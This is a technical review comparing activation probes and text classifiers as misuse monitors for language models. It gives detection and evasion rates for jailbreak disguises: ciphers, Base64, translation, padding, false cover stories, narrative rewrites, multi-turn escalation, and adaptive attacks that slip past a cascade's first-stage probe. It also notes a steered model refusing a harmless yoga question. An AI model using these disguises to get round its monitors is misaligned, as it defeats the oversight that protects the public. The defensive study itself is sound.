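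One study fine-tuned five classifiers on prompts with replies, then tested them with and without the replies. It measured performance by AUPRC, the area under the curve of precision (the share of flags that are correct) against the true positive rate. Guessing would score about 0.036, the share of exchanges that were harmful. Llama Guard 3, Meta's open guard model, scored 0.885 with the reply and 0.052 without it. This gap may overstate what the reply adds, because Llama Guard was trained only on prompts with replies and their absence alone could have made it fail. The other four classifiers scored between 0.65 and 0.71 with the reply and between 0.38 and 0.51 without it.

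The classifiers reached about 85% to 95% of their full score from the first 30% of a reply, so a system could often stop a harmful reply early. Part of this early signal probably comes from refusals, which are usually obvious from the first few words. An attacker could ask for a long harmless opening, so the classifier has to keep reading.

### Decoding before judging

Yang and colleagues put a decoding step in front of Llama Guard 3. The step first checks whether the message is in Base64, a standard encoding that turns data into letters and digits, and decodes it if so. Otherwise, a language detector checks whether the message is in Zulu, and if so a translation program turns it into English. For anything else, the step tries every shift of a Caesar cipher, which moves each letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet, and keeps the version the detector identifies as English. Llama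 Guard then classifies the decoded text.

They also fine-tuned Llama Guard on examples of the ten jailbreaks in their test. The table gives the share of harmful prompts that each version caught.

| Disguise | Llama Guard 3 | DecipherGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Base64 | 2.6% | 98.7% |
| Caesar cipher | 4.8% | 84.9% |
| Zulu | 32.7% | 76.3% |
| All ten jailbreaks | 57.7% | 94.1% |

Fine-tuning accounts for more of the gain than decoding does. Across all ten jailbreaks, Llama Guard caught 76.2% with decoding alone, 92.3% with fine-tuning alone and 94.1% with both. But the fine-tuning examples used the same disguises as the test, often on the same underlying requests, and all of them were harmful. The guard may therefore have learned to flag Base64 itself, just as the probe in the CIFR study may have learned to flag ciphers. Yang and colleagues measured the guard's 1.1% false positive rate on plain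 English prompts, so it doesn't show how often the guard flags harmless encoded ones.

The version with decoding alone is better evidence, since it had no training on disguises. If decoding affected only the three encodings, it must have raised average detection on them from 13% to about 75%. Llama Guard detected 82% of the same requests in plain words, so its difficulty with these encodings was mostly in reading them.

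A fixed decoder reverses only the disguises that its developers anticipated. *Baszta* (2026) presents a Polish safety classifier with a similar step, which replaces look-alike letters, repairs spacing and turns numbers used as letters back into letters. On text with look-alike letters, this step raised the classifier's score from 0.477 to 0.496, the same as on clean text. But the developers had applied the disguises themselves, and they acknowledge that the test does not cover an attacker who adapts.

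A general language model can try to decode a message without a list of encoding schemes. Claude Sonnet may have done this in the CIFR study, or it may only have noticed that most of the messages were gibberish. *SinoGlyphBench* (2026) tested 12 general models on moderating Chinese text with visually altered characters. Their accuracy was only 5.0 percentage points lower than on the original text.

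### How text classifiers do against each kind of disguise

In *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters*, Xin, Chen and colleagues (2025) ran ten published jailbreaks against seven models and six filters. They found that nearly every jailbreak could be detected by at least one filter, but this is weak evidence because one of the six, Prompt Guard, also flagged every harmless prompt. The results for o3, a 2025 reasoning model from OpenAI, are more informative. For attacks on GPT-4o, the table gives the share of attempts that passed checks of both the prompt and the reply.

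| Disguise | OpenAI moderation API | Llama Guard | o3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encrypted request inside a coding task (CodeChameleon) | 41% | 13% | 2% |
| Reworded request nested in another scenario (ReNeLLM) | 39% | 3% | 1% |
| Request split into smaller parts (DrAttack) | 50% | 17% | 3% |
| Gradual escalation over several turns (Crescendo) | 23% | 4% | 1% |
| False positive rate on plain harmless prompts | 5% | 6% | 14% |

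The strongest model, o3, missed the fewest harmful requests under every disguise, but it also raised the most false alarms, flagging 14% of the harmless prompts. Those prompts were close in topic to the harmful ones, so the rate would be lower on ordinary traffic. Checking the reply helped the weaker filters a great deal with encrypted requests. Llama Guard flagged 39% of the encrypted prompts and 85% of the replies to them.

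Xin and colleagues suggest that o3 did well because it reasons before it judges. *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?* (Na, 2026) tested this by training two guards from the same Llama model on the same data, only one of which wrote out its reasoning before its verdict. Their F1 scores were almost equal, 81.35% with reasoning and 81.42% without. When Na had a reasoning guard write its reasoning again, the verdict changed on only about 5% of inputs, so the verdict was mostly determined before the guard began to write.

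Na accepts that the benchmarks may be too easy for reasoning to improve scores. Earlier work found that written reasoning helps mainly with mathematics and symbolic problems. Decoding a cipher resembles those problems more than judging a readable sentence does, so reasoning may still help with surface obfuscation even if it adds little elsewhere.

The October 2026 study *Same Attack, Different Judge* tested newer models on 100 harmful requests. It compared five general models from the GPT and GLM families with Jev, a classifier from TypeSafe AI that answers preset questions with probabilities and writes no text. The six systems flagged 79% to 89% of the undisguised requests. The figures below are the share of those flagged requests that got through once the researchers disguised them.

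When requests were translated into Chinese, 8% to 14% got past each system, with no clear difference between the systems. These rates are only a little above the noise, because the general models changed their verdicts on about 5% to 9% of inputs when the researchers sent the same text twice. Jev's large apparent advantage in an earlier run disappeared once the translations were complete. In that run, the translating model had silently refused 43% of the requests. Jev did worst on Base64, where 10% of requests got through, and on text with letters replaced by numbers, where 9% did. No request with look-alike letters got past it.

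Padding harmful requests with up to 16,000 tokens of harmless filler got at most 5% of them through. The researchers call this result inconclusive because nearly all the requests were so plainly harmful that they scored far above the threshold. Filler may have more effect on borderline requests.

Simple cover stories also rarely worked. Claiming to be a security researcher, putting the request in a novel or calling it educational got at most 6% of requests past the general models and 1% past Jev. Asking for a general explanation of why someone might do the harmful thing, for a safety-training slide, was much more effective. It got about 55% of requests past the two GPT models, 15% to 28% past the GLM models and 9% past Jev. Allowing these requests is not necessarily an error, since an explanation of motives may do little harm. The study did not examine how an assistant would have replied.

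The researchers tested purpose-built guard models only on other tasks, including one on phishing emails. When they added a sentence calling the email a training example, Llama Guard 3 missed 62% of the phishing emails it had previously caught. The general models missed between 0% and 28%, and Jev missed none. Specialised safety training evidently does not protect a classifier from a false statement of purpose. The researchers tested no probes, so the study does not show whether probes would have done better on any of these disguises.

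### What a disguise costs the attacker

Even when a disguise gets past the classifier, it may make the model's answer worse. Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025) measured this loss in *The Jailbreak Tax*. They trained models to refuse harmless questions on subjects such as mathematics, where answers can be graded, then used jailbreaks to get past the refusals. One jailbreak cut accuracy by 92%.

The loss can vary widely between disguises. One cut Claude Opus 4's accuracy on GPQA Diamond, a set of science questions, from 74.2% to 32.3%, while another cut it to 49%. The questions have four options, so guessing would score about 25%. The model therefore kept about 15% of its advantage over guessing under the first disguise and about half under the second.

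These results imply that forcing attackers into heavier disguises can reduce the harm they do, even when their requests get through. A disguised request may still be unsafe to answer, because a test score is only a rough guide to how useful weapon instructions would be, and an attacker can try many times.

More capable models also lose less accuracy when jailbroken. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* tested 28 jailbreaks, 19 of them based on ciphers, on five sets of biology and science questions. Claude Haiku 4.5 lost 33.1% of its accuracy on average, but Claude Opus 4.6 lost only 7.7% when allowed to think for as long as possible. Across all the models, accuracy fell nearly twice as much on GPQA Diamond, which needs the most reasoning, as on a test of recalled biology facts. But in an early experiment on a task with many steps, a version of Opus 4.6 had an average loss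 of 40%. The paper recommends that developers not count on this loss when they argue that a model is safe.

The same decoding problem affects a text classifier. The paper found that Claude Opus 4.5 could read four ciphers that Haiku 4.5 could not, and Anthropic has built classifiers from Haiku 4.5. A small classifier can still block a cipher it cannot read by treating encoded text as suspicious, and Anthropic trains its classifiers to block some ciphers. In a test with 25 harmful biology requests, most of the 28 jailbreaks almost never got past Anthropic's deployed exchange classifier. Complex ciphers got past it 52% to 92% of the time, but they reduced the model's accuracy by about a third.

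### Cost and delay

The main objection to text classifiers is the amount of computation they need, because each one must process the whole exchange again. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues estimate that a probe on every layer of Gemma 3 27B needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, needs about 8 billion, roughly 20,000 times as many. Anthropic's first classifiers increased the computation needed to run Claude by 23.7%, and the exchange classifier used about 50% more computation than the separate classifiers it replaced.

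Developers can recover much of this without reading activations. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues built a cascade of two text classifiers, in which the smaller one screened all traffic and passed about 10% to the larger one. With newer models and more efficient software, the cascade cost 28% as much to run as the separate classifiers. Participants in a reward programme found five high-risk vulnerabilities in 569,000 queries, almost the same rate as for the single exchange classifier. However, experts outside the programme found universal jailbreaks for the cascade, using automated tools and considerable effort.

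Strong general models are slower and more expensive. In tests by Xin and colleagues, o3 took 7.22 seconds and cost just under one cent per conversation, while Llama Guard took 0.028 seconds. At that price, checking a million conversations with o3 would cost $9,600, or $960 if a cheaper classifier sent it only a tenth of them. The general models in *Same Attack, Different Judge* typically took between 4 and 24 seconds to judge a request. Jev took 0.7 seconds but wrongly flagged 27% of harmless requests, compared with 9% to 17% for the general models.

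Some of the delay comes from the guard writing out its reasoning. *Robust and Efficient Guardrails with Latent Reasoning* (2026) trained a guard to reason in its internal states instead, which made it 12.9 times faster than one that writes its reasoning, with similar accuracy. A developer can also run the classifier while the protected model is writing and cut off the reply if the verdict changes. The user then waits less, but may see the start of a harmful answer before the classifier stops it.

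## Tests of both on the same attacks, and the case for combining them

A fair comparison of a probe with a text classifier uses the same training data, the same part of each exchange and the same attacks for both, with thresholds set so that both flag the same share of harmless traffic. Few studies meet all these conditions. Anthropic and Google DeepMind have run some of the most informative comparisons, because they can read the activations of their own large models and have large collections of attacks.

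### Simple probes against classifiers of several sizes

Cunningham, Peng and colleagues compared probes on a large Claude 3 Sonnet model with text classifiers trained from smaller models in the same family. The classifiers cost roughly 25%, 9%, 2% and 0.6% as much to run as the protected model. Every monitor read only the prompt. The three probes were all linear but handled the tokens differently:

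- The mean probe averages the activations of all the tokens and scores the average.
- The moving-average probe gives each token a score s_t between 0 and 1, computes m_t = 0.5 × s_t + 0.5 × m_(t−1) along the text, and takes the largest m_t.
- The suffix probe adds a question about whether the prompt contains harmful biological information, then reads the activation at the question's last token.

A single token scoring 1 among tokens scoring 0 raises the moving average m_t only to 0.5, but four in a row raise it to 0.94.

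The harmful test set had about 6,500 prompts. About 4,000 were dangerous biology questions that the researchers had disguised, partly with methods that did not appear in the training data. The rest came from people who had attacked an earlier Anthropic system.

The mean probe did worse than the smallest classifier, probably because long prompts drowned out the harmful part. The moving-average and suffix probes scored between classifiers 2% and 9% of the protected model's size, and Anthropic's summary describes linear probes as comparable to the 2% classifier. The moving-average probe uses about 0.1% as much compute as the protected model, or a twentieth as much as the 2% classifier. These compute figures are only illustrative because Anthropic keeps its models' designs confidential. The larger classifiers still did better, so the probe's advantage in this test was that it used less compute.

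As a compromise, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues also retrained a copy of the protected model's last layer to judge prompts. This used about 4% as much compute as the protected model and did about as well as the 25% classifier. Compared with full classifiers that had the same test score, it did worse on prompts like its training data, so its performance dropped less on unfamiliar attacks. They attribute this smaller drop to the larger model underneath. If they are right, a monitor detects new disguises better when it uses a more capable model's representation of the text.

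### Nine kinds of prompt on Gemini

Kramár and colleagues trained probes on about 3,200 short prompts, most of them requests for help with cyberattacks, and tested them on nine kinds of prompt. They compared the probes with Gemini models that were given written instructions for the task but not trained specifically for it. The table gives the results for two of the Gemini models, two linear probes and the probe that the researchers selected for further work.

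| Test set | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Mean linear probe | Moving-average linear probe | Selected probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Harmless prompts flagged** | | | | | |
| Ordinary coding requests | 0.3% | 0.2% | 1.05% | 1.01% | 0.7% |
| Security questions | 14.09% | 6.71% | 11.41% | 16.78% | 6.71% |
| Very long coding prompts | 0.7% | 0.2% | 0.5% | 13.55% | 1.23% |
| Security conversations over several turns | 19.67% | 13.11% | 8.20% | 75.41% | 11.48% |
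| **Attacks missed** | | | | | |
| Short, undisguised | 8.58% | 16.01% | 13.69% | 11.37% | 8.58% |
| Long inputs | 6.06% | 13.42% | 99.13% | 1.73% | 3.03% |
| Escalation over several turns | 13.51% | 20.85% | 63.32% | 5.41% | 26.25% |
| Known jailbreaks | 8.74% | 10.64% | 70.48% | 2.95% | 2.41% |
| Narrative disguise | 20.65% | 33.87% | 47.56% | 14.15% | 42.46% |
| **Weighted error** | 2.04% | 2.21% | 6.18% | 8.63% | 2.64% |

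The results on long inputs depend mostly on how a probe combines its tokens. In the selected probe, a small neural network first transforms each token's activation. The probe then gives token j a value v_j, which is high for content that looks harmful, and a positive weight α_j, which sets how much the token counts. For every run of ten tokens, it computes

(sum of α_j × v_j) / (sum of α_j)

and keeps the highest result in the prompt. It does this with ten sets of learned weights and adds the results.

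Suppose again that a harmful request of 50 tokens scores +4 per token and the padding around it scores −2. With equal weights, a 10-token window inside the request averages +4 however much padding there is. A window of padding with one stray +4 token averages (4 − 18) / 10 = −1.4, so it raises no alarm. This protection against false alarms is weaker if the probe gives the stray token much more weight than its neighbours. At 20 times their weight, the window scores +2.1.

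A standard attention probe, which takes its weighted average over the whole prompt, missed 87.88% of the long attacks. Training it on long prompts cut the miss rate to 1.34% but took 22 times as much compute. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a smaller language model, missed 55.41%, so padding can also defeat a weak text classifier.

On known jailbreaks, the selected probe missed 2.41% of requests and Flash missed 8.74%. The probe missed 8.58% of the same requests in their plain form, so the jailbreaks made them easier for it to detect. The probe may have been reacting to traces of the jailbreaks themselves, such as an odd string of characters at the end, which would weaken the result as support for reading activations. Harmless prompts with the same jailbreaks applied would have shown whether this happened, but the test set had none.

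The result was the opposite for attacks that Gemini 2.5 Pro had rewritten as stories. The selected probe missed 42.46% of them, about twice as many as Flash. The researchers had tuned the rewriting to get past a monitor as well as to draw a harmful reply. If that monitor was a probe, this test would be harder for probes than for language models. The selected probe also missed twice as many attacks spread over several turns as Flash did, perhaps because its training data included only 41 multi-turn attacks.

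These comparisons were made at different false positive rates. The Gemini models answered yes or no, which fixed their error rates, while the researchers could adjust the threshold of each probe. The moving-average probe missed the fewest narrative attacks in the table, but it flagged three quarters of the harmless security conversations.

The weighted error combines the results from all nine test sets. Flash has the lowest, at 2.04%. Kramár and colleagues write that one of their probes, a variant of the selected one, outperforms all the language models, but its weighted error is 2.50%. Applying the published weights to the rates in the table does not reproduce the published totals, but Flash still has the lowest error.

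An earlier version of the metric may explain the claim. It weighted missed attacks one-fifth as heavily as the later version, and under it two probes beat every language model, with errors of 0.87% and 0.88% compared with 0.94% for Pro and 1.32% for Flash. Those probes used stricter thresholds, and at those settings the selected probe missed 69.61% of narrative attacks. The best monitor overall therefore depends on how a developer weighs missed attacks against false alarms, and the error bars are wide. There is firmer evidence that the best probes came close to Flash's performance at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost.

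### When both monitors have the same training

In the Gemini study, only the probes were trained on labelled examples. The same is true of preliminary tests in *Beyond Linear Probes* (2025), where probes outperformed GPT-4o mini, Claude 3 Haiku and o3-mini, which were given only written instructions.

*Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, November 2026) reports results for a probe trained on more than a million labelled pieces of transcripts in which a model carried out tasks with tools. With thresholds set to flag at most 5% of harmless transcripts, the probe detected 93.1% of harmful pieces, while a text monitor built on the language model Kimi K3 detected 72.7%. Here too, if Kimi K3 had no comparable training, the probe's advantage may come as much from its training data as from its access to activations.

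In *When Do Model Internals Help?*, Guan, Chen and Pan (2026) removed this difference by training four probes and a text classifier on the same prompts and replies. They also tested Qwen3Guard, a 4-billion-parameter guard model, without further training. All the monitors judged replies from Qwen2.5 32B. The best probe had an AUROC of 0.982, compared with 0.995 for the trained text classifier and 0.996 for Qwen3Guard.

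The gap was larger when the researchers used fixed thresholds meant to flag 5% of harmless replies. On the test data, the best probe caught 98.6% of harmful replies but flagged 19.0% of harmless ones, while Qwen3Guard caught 96.8% and flagged 5.6%.

Probes did better when the monitors had to judge a reply as the model wrote it. A probe that averaged its scores over a moving window caught 91.3% of harmful replies and raised false alarms on 1.7% of harmless ones. Qwen3Guard, which is built to judge partial replies, caught 94.8% with false alarms on 5.8%, but it needed about 760,000 times as much extra computation as the probe. The text classifier trained on the same data as the probes caught only 57.5%, with false alarms on 16.3%.

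Guan and colleagues also used this probe on replies that other models had written, by running the finished text through Qwen2.5 32B. Blocking the replies it flagged cut the success rate of jailbreaks against a weakened 14-billion-parameter model from 50% to 4.2% and raised the share of harmless requests refused from 10.8% to 12.4%. The probe never saw the activations of the model that wrote the replies, so its success came from Qwen2.5 32B's representation of the text.

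In *How Much Do Activation Monitors Benefit from Original Model Computations?*, Oldfield, Im and colleagues (2026) found something similar in a more controlled test. They trained some monitors on the model's original internal states and others on its states from reprocessing the conversation in a different format or wording. The monitors had to predict whether a user's hint or an instruction planted in a document had changed the model's answer. Access to the original states improved AUROC by at most 0.014 over the best alternative.

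If this also holds for misuse, a company that rents a closed model could run an open model on the same conversation and probe that instead. It would keep much of the benefit but lose the savings in compute, because the open model would have to process all the text again.

### A probe that reads every layer

In 2026, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues built a stronger linear probe on Claude Sonnet 4. For each token, they joined the activations from all the layers into one long vector and computed a single score z_t from it. They then averaged each score with those of the 15 tokens before it:

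z̄_t = (z_t + z_(t−1) + … + z_(t−15)) / 16

The training labels posed a problem, because each label covered a whole exchange. A harmful exchange may open with several harmless paragraphs, and ordinary training would push the probe to call those paragraphs harmful too. The researchers avoided this by weighting each position by its own score:

w_t = exp(z̄_t) / (sum of exp(z̄) over all positions)

loss = sum over t of w_t × error_t

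Here error_t is −log(p_t) in a harmful exchange and −log(1 − p_t) in a harmless one, where p_t = sigmoid(z̄_t).

Suppose a harmful exchange has 100 positions scoring −3, followed by 20 scoring +3. The last 20 carry about 99% of the weight, so training barely penalises the probe for scoring the opening as harmless. In a harmless exchange with one position at +3 and 119 at −3, the one position at +3 carries 77% of the weight. Training therefore penalises isolated false alarms heavily, which suits a monitor that can stop a reply at any point.

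The test used about 7,000 exchanges in which people who had not contributed to the training data tried to get information about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The researchers set each monitor's threshold to flag 0.1% of WildChat, and both the probe and the text classifiers read the prompt and the reply. About 1.4% of attacks got past the probe. It beat a text classifier about a third the size of Claude Haiku 4.5 and almost matched one built on Haiku 4.5. Versions of the probe that read fewer layers, or lacked the smoothing or the weighted loss, did worse.

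However, the probe flagged more harmless scientific requests than the text classifiers did. WildChat consists mostly of everyday conversations, so monitors with equal false positive rates on it can flag biologists' harmless requests at very different rates. If the researchers had set the thresholds on harmless science questions instead of WildChat, the probe would probably have missed more attacks relative to the text classifiers.

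### Which systems the attacks were built to beat

Attacks are hardest to detect for the monitor that the attackers were trying to beat. Suppose that two monitors each miss 10% of attacks and that their misses are independent. If attackers can test against only one monitor and keep only the attacks it misses, the other will still miss about 10% of those. A test on the kept attacks would make the second monitor look far better, although the two are equally good.

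Both Anthropic comparisons may favour the probe in this way. In the 2025 study, the attackers didn't know about the probes and had targeted newer Claude models protected by different text classifiers. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues point out that probes could be relatively weaker when attacked directly. The 7,000 exchanges in the 2026 study also came from people attacking Anthropic's systems, and the earlier systems described in that paper used only text classifiers.

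The bias is smaller than in the example because the collections include failed attempts as well as successes, and the tests used different classifiers from the ones the attackers had faced. A disguise that fools one text classifier may still tend to fool another with similar training. The 2025 collection also kept only attacks whose replies a text classifier had judged harmful, so it leaves out attacks whose disguised replies fooled that classifier.

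These results show that probes do well against attacks designed for other defences. This is useful to a developer adding a probe to a system that already has a text classifier, but it is weaker evidence of how long the probe's advantage would last once attackers adapted to it.

### Whether the two monitors miss different attacks

Combining two monitors helps only if they miss different attacks. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often two judges make the same mistake. Applied to two monitors with miss rates p₁ and p₂, it is

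share of attacks that both miss = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)),

where ρ is the correlation between their misses. If each monitor misses 10% of attacks and their misses are independent, both miss 1%. At ρ = 0.3, both miss 3.7%, and at ρ = 1 the second monitor adds nothing.

Several studies suggest that a probe and a text classifier have less correlated errors than two text classifiers do. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues compared how the monitors ranked the same jailbreak attempts. The smaller text classifier's ranking matched the Haiku 4.5 classifier's more closely than the probe's did, even though the probe had been trained on a text classifier's scores. *Activation Monitoring* reports that the errors of probes and text classifiers were uncorrelated.

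*When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) compares a probe on Llama 3.1 8B with Llama Guard. The probe caught 59.5% of jailbreaks and Llama Guard caught 28.9%, at similar false positive rates of 3.7% and 3.0%. Llama Guard did better on plain harmful requests, catching 97.4% to the probe's 64.7%. The researchers kept each test dataset out of the probe's training, so the probe had not just learned that dataset's style.

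If the two monitors missed jailbreaks independently, a system that blocked whatever either one flagged would catch 71% of them. It could also block up to 6.7% of harmless prompts, the sum of the two monitors' false positive rates. Lowering the probe's threshold raised its detection of jailbreaks to 71.2% without Llama Guard. A fair test of a combination therefore has to hold its total false positive rate fixed.

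Cunningham, Wei and colleagues combined pairs of monitors by averaging their scores and setting a new threshold that flagged 0.1% of WildChat. The probe and the Haiku 4.5 classifier together let through substantially fewer attacks than either alone. Pairing the two text classifiers helped only a little and took more compute. The researchers chose the best weights for the averages on the same attacks they tested on, which inflates the result, but equal weights did nearly as well.

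Gorbett and colleagues found that reading activations doesn't by itself make errors independent. They asked pairs of models to judge factual claims and compared their text answers with probes on their activations. Probes reduced the share of false claims that both judges accepted from 13% to 9%, but only because each probe was more accurate. The probes' errors were as correlated as those of the text answers. This experiment paired probes with probes, so it does not contradict Anthropic's result. The benefit in Anthropic's system may come partly from combining monitors built on different models.

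### Ensembles and cascades

An ensemble runs two monitors and combines their scores. If it runs a text classifier on every exchange, it saves nothing. A cascade avoids most of the cost because the classifier reads only what the probe passes on. If the probe costs c₁ per exchange, the classifier costs c₂ and the probe passes on a fraction f of harmless traffic, the average cost is about

c₁ + f × c₂.

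In the 2025 Anthropic study, the moving-average probe used 0.1% as much compute as the protected model, and the second stage was a classifier as large as that model. If the probe passed 5% of prompts to the classifier, the two together would use 5.1% as much compute as running the classifier on every prompt. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues found that such a cascade could cut compute more than tenfold with little loss of accuracy. Some cascades did slightly better than the large classifier alone, because the probe screened out many harmless prompts that the classifier would have wrongly flagged.

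Kramár and colleagues used a cascade with two thresholds, which allows a prompt if the probe's score is low, flags it if the score is high, and sends the rest to a Gemini model. Sending about 8% of prompts to Gemini Flash gave a lower weighted error than using either the probe or Flash alone. The researchers got this result by trying different thresholds on the test data, and most of the confidence intervals overlap, so the cost saving is better established than the gain in accuracy.

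In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) looked for conversations where a model's answer could have serious consequences, such as medical advice. This category is broader than misuse. Their best probe caught 43% of these conversations at a 1% false positive rate, compared with 55% for the best language model. They also built cascades, which sent the cases closest to the probe's median score to a language model and averaged the two scores. Adding a small classifier that was less accurate than the probe still improved the result, which suggests that the two made different errors. However, no cascade did better than the strongest language model, Llama 3.3 70B, on its own.

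Anthropic's production system combines a cascade with an ensemble. A probe on Claude Sonnet 4.5 scores every exchange as the model writes its reply. If the score passes a threshold, a classifier built on Haiku 4.5 reads the exchange too, and the system computes

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score.

The table applies this rule to three invented exchanges. In these examples, the system calls the classifier when the probe's score is above 0 and refuses when the final score is above 1.

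| Exchange | Probe score | Classifier score | Final score | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful request in a cipher | +1 | +3 | 1.90 | Refused |
| Toxicologist's harmless question | +2 | −4 | −0.70 | Answered |
| Harmful request in a story | −2 | Not computed | None | Answered |

In the second exchange, the classifier corrects the probe's false alarm. In the third, the system never calls the classifier, which might have scored the exchange +6. That would have made the final score 1.60 and led to a refusal.

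In a month of real traffic, the probe passed about 5.5% of exchanges to the classifier, and the system flagged 0.05% of all exchanges for refusal. Fewer than one in a hundred calls to the classifier therefore led to a refusal. The system used about a fortieth as much computation as the single exchange classifier, and about an eighth as much as the earlier cascade of two text classifiers.

People trying to break the system made about 198,000 attempts over an estimated 1,736 hours and found one high-risk vulnerability, after 30 hours of work. None found a method that got the system to answer all eight target questions in enough detail to count as a universal jailbreak. Unlike the tests on stored attacks, this test let people attack a system that included the probe.

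The new system had the lowest vulnerability rate of Anthropic's four systems, but one vulnerability is too few to rank them reliably. The earlier cascade of text classifiers had five in 569,000 queries. If the new system were just as easy to break, it would still do at least this well about half the time. The evidence that adding the probe reduced the compute the system needs is much stronger than the evidence that it made the system more robust. Nobody attacked the probe on its own, so the result does not show how much of the protection came from it.

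### Keeping the first stage quiet

A cascade can catch only the attacks that its first stage, the probe, passes on, as the story in the table illustrates. An attacker may therefore need to fool only the probe.

Anthropic's design makes this harder in two ways. The probe's threshold is low, so a disguised request has to score below the top 5.5% of ordinary traffic, whereas a probe that refused requests directly might flag only the top 0.1%. The attacker also has to keep the score low throughout the reply, so a prompt that hides its purpose may fail once the model starts to write harmful content.

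These measures may not be enough if a disguise lowers the score a lot. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) tested a middle-layer probe that blocked 89 of 100 plain harmful prompts. An adaptive attack got all 300 of its prompts past the probe. The probe's threshold was −5.2, and the highest score among the 300 was −10.5. The probe already blocked 26% of harmless prompts from the same benchmark, and lowering the threshold enough to catch even one of the 300 would have blocked even more. This probe read one layer and refused requests directly, so Anthropic's all-layer probe might do better.

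A cascade of text classifiers has the same weakness. Its first stage must also use little compute, and experts found universal jailbreaks for Anthropic's earlier version. Running a strong text classifier on every exchange would remove this weakness but lose most of the compute savings.

A precaution that takes less compute is to send the classifier a random sample of the exchanges that the probe does not flag. In Anthropic's system, checking 1% of them would increase the number of classifier calls by about a sixth. This would rarely stop any given attack, but if someone used the same disguise 300 times, there would be about a 95% chance that at least one exchange reached the classifier. The developer could then investigate the account and add the disguise to the probe's training data.

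## Which internal signal survives a disguise

A cascade works only if its probe gives disguised requests a high score, which depends on what the probe has learned to detect. It may detect that the model represents a request as harmful, or that the model is about to refuse. These two signals nearly always occur together on plainly worded requests, so a probe trained on such requests could rely on either. A successful jailbreak separates them because, by definition, it stops the model from refusing.

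### Finding a direction by subtraction

The simplest way to find a direction in activation space is to subtract one average from another. Researchers run harmful and harmless prompts through a model, record the activation at one layer and one token, and compute the difference of means:

d = (mean activation on harmful prompts) − (mean activation on harmless prompts).

In a simplified example where activations have only three entries, two harmful prompts have activations (4, 0, 1) and (2, 2, 1), which average (3, 1, 1). Two harmless prompts have (2, −1, −1) and (0, 1, −1), which average (1, 0, −1). Subtracting the harmless average from the harmful one gives d = (2, 1, 2), which has length √(4 + 1 + 4) = 3.

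A new request with activation h gets the score (h · d) / 3, the projection of h onto d. The harmful average scores 3 and the harmless average scores 0, so the midpoint, 1.5, is a natural threshold. The table shows the results for one harmful request, written in plain words and in two disguises.

| Version of the request | Activation | Projection on d | Cosine with d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | (2, 2, 0) | 2 | 0.71 |
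| Disguise A | (3, 2, −1) | 2 | 0.53 |
| Disguise B | (1, 3, −1) | 1 | 0.30 |

Disguise A moves the activation at right angles to d, so the projection stays at 2 and the monitor still flags the request. Disguise B moves the activation partly against d, which lowers the projection enough that the monitor doesn't flag the request. Some papers instead report the cosine, which is the projection divided by the length of the activation. Disguise A lowers the cosine because it lengthens the activation without changing the projection.

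### Why signs of refusal make a poor alarm

*Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) applied this method to 13 open chat models with 1.8 billion to 72 billion parameters. The researchers read activations at the template tokens, the markers that the software adds after the user's message to signal the model's turn. Each combination of layer and template token gave a candidate direction, and they kept the one with the most useful effect on refusal. Adding this direction to a model's activations made the model refuse harmless requests. Gemma 7B, for example, declined to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga might be dangerous.

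The training prompts could not separate harm from refusal, since chat models refuse nearly all plainly harmful requests and answer most harmless ones. Arditi and colleagues then chose the direction by its effect on behaviour, which favoured refusal. They also found that adversarial suffixes, strings of odd characters added to the end of a request, suppress this direction. A monitor that relied on it would lose its signal as the jailbreak took effect.

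Suppose a model refuses every request that scores above 2 on the refusal direction. A monitor with the same threshold flags only requests that the model would refuse anyway. Lowering the monitor's threshold to 1 also catches jailbreaks that score between 1 and 2, along with any harmless requests in that range, but it misses a jailbreak that lowers the score to 0. Real models don't follow this rule exactly, but Karne's probe showed the same tendency, since it did worst on the softly worded requests that the model would answer.

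A developer who labels training prompts by whether the model refused them could accidentally build a refusal monitor instead of a misuse monitor. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) computes its direction from prompts that a model did and did not refuse. This suits a study of refusal, but in training data for a misuse monitor it would label successful jailbreaks as harmless.

### Two signals at two tokens

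Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, separated the harmfulness and refusal signals by studying models' mistakes. They collected harmful requests that a model had answered and harmless ones that it had refused, none of which used jailbreaks. They then checked whether the activations for these requests were closer to those for harmful requests the model had refused or harmless requests it had answered.

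At the last token of the user's message, activations grouped by whether the request was harmful, even when the model had answered a harmful request or refused a harmless one. At the last template token, they grouped by whether the model refused. Zhao and colleagues therefore took a harmfulness direction from the end of the message and a refusal direction from the end of the template. In Llama 2, the two directions were almost at right angles, with a cosine of about 0.1 according to their slides.

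The grouping at the template token may also have arisen because the model misjudged how harmful those requests were, in which case both tokens would represent harm. Zhao and colleagues tested this by also asking the model, in the same prompt, whether the request could cause harm. The model had to answer "Certainly" or "No". For a request to bake a cake, the correct answer is "No", which is also a typical word of refusal. Adding the refusal direction to the activations left the answer at "No", while adding the harmfulness direction changed it to "Certainly". If the harmfulness direction only triggered refusal, the answer would have stayed "No".

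On jailbreak prompts, the refusal signal fell overall, but the harmfulness signal stayed high for some. Zhao and colleagues used the harmfulness signal to build Latent Guard, which labels a prompt by whether its activation at the end of the message is closer to the harmful or the harmless group. On persuasion prompts that had jailbroken the model Qwen2, Latent Guard was right 75% of the time, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3. This was one of Latent Guard's best results, and the two had closer accuracy in other tests. Latent Guard also did well on harmless requests that the models had wrongly refused, which a refusal monitor would tend to flag.

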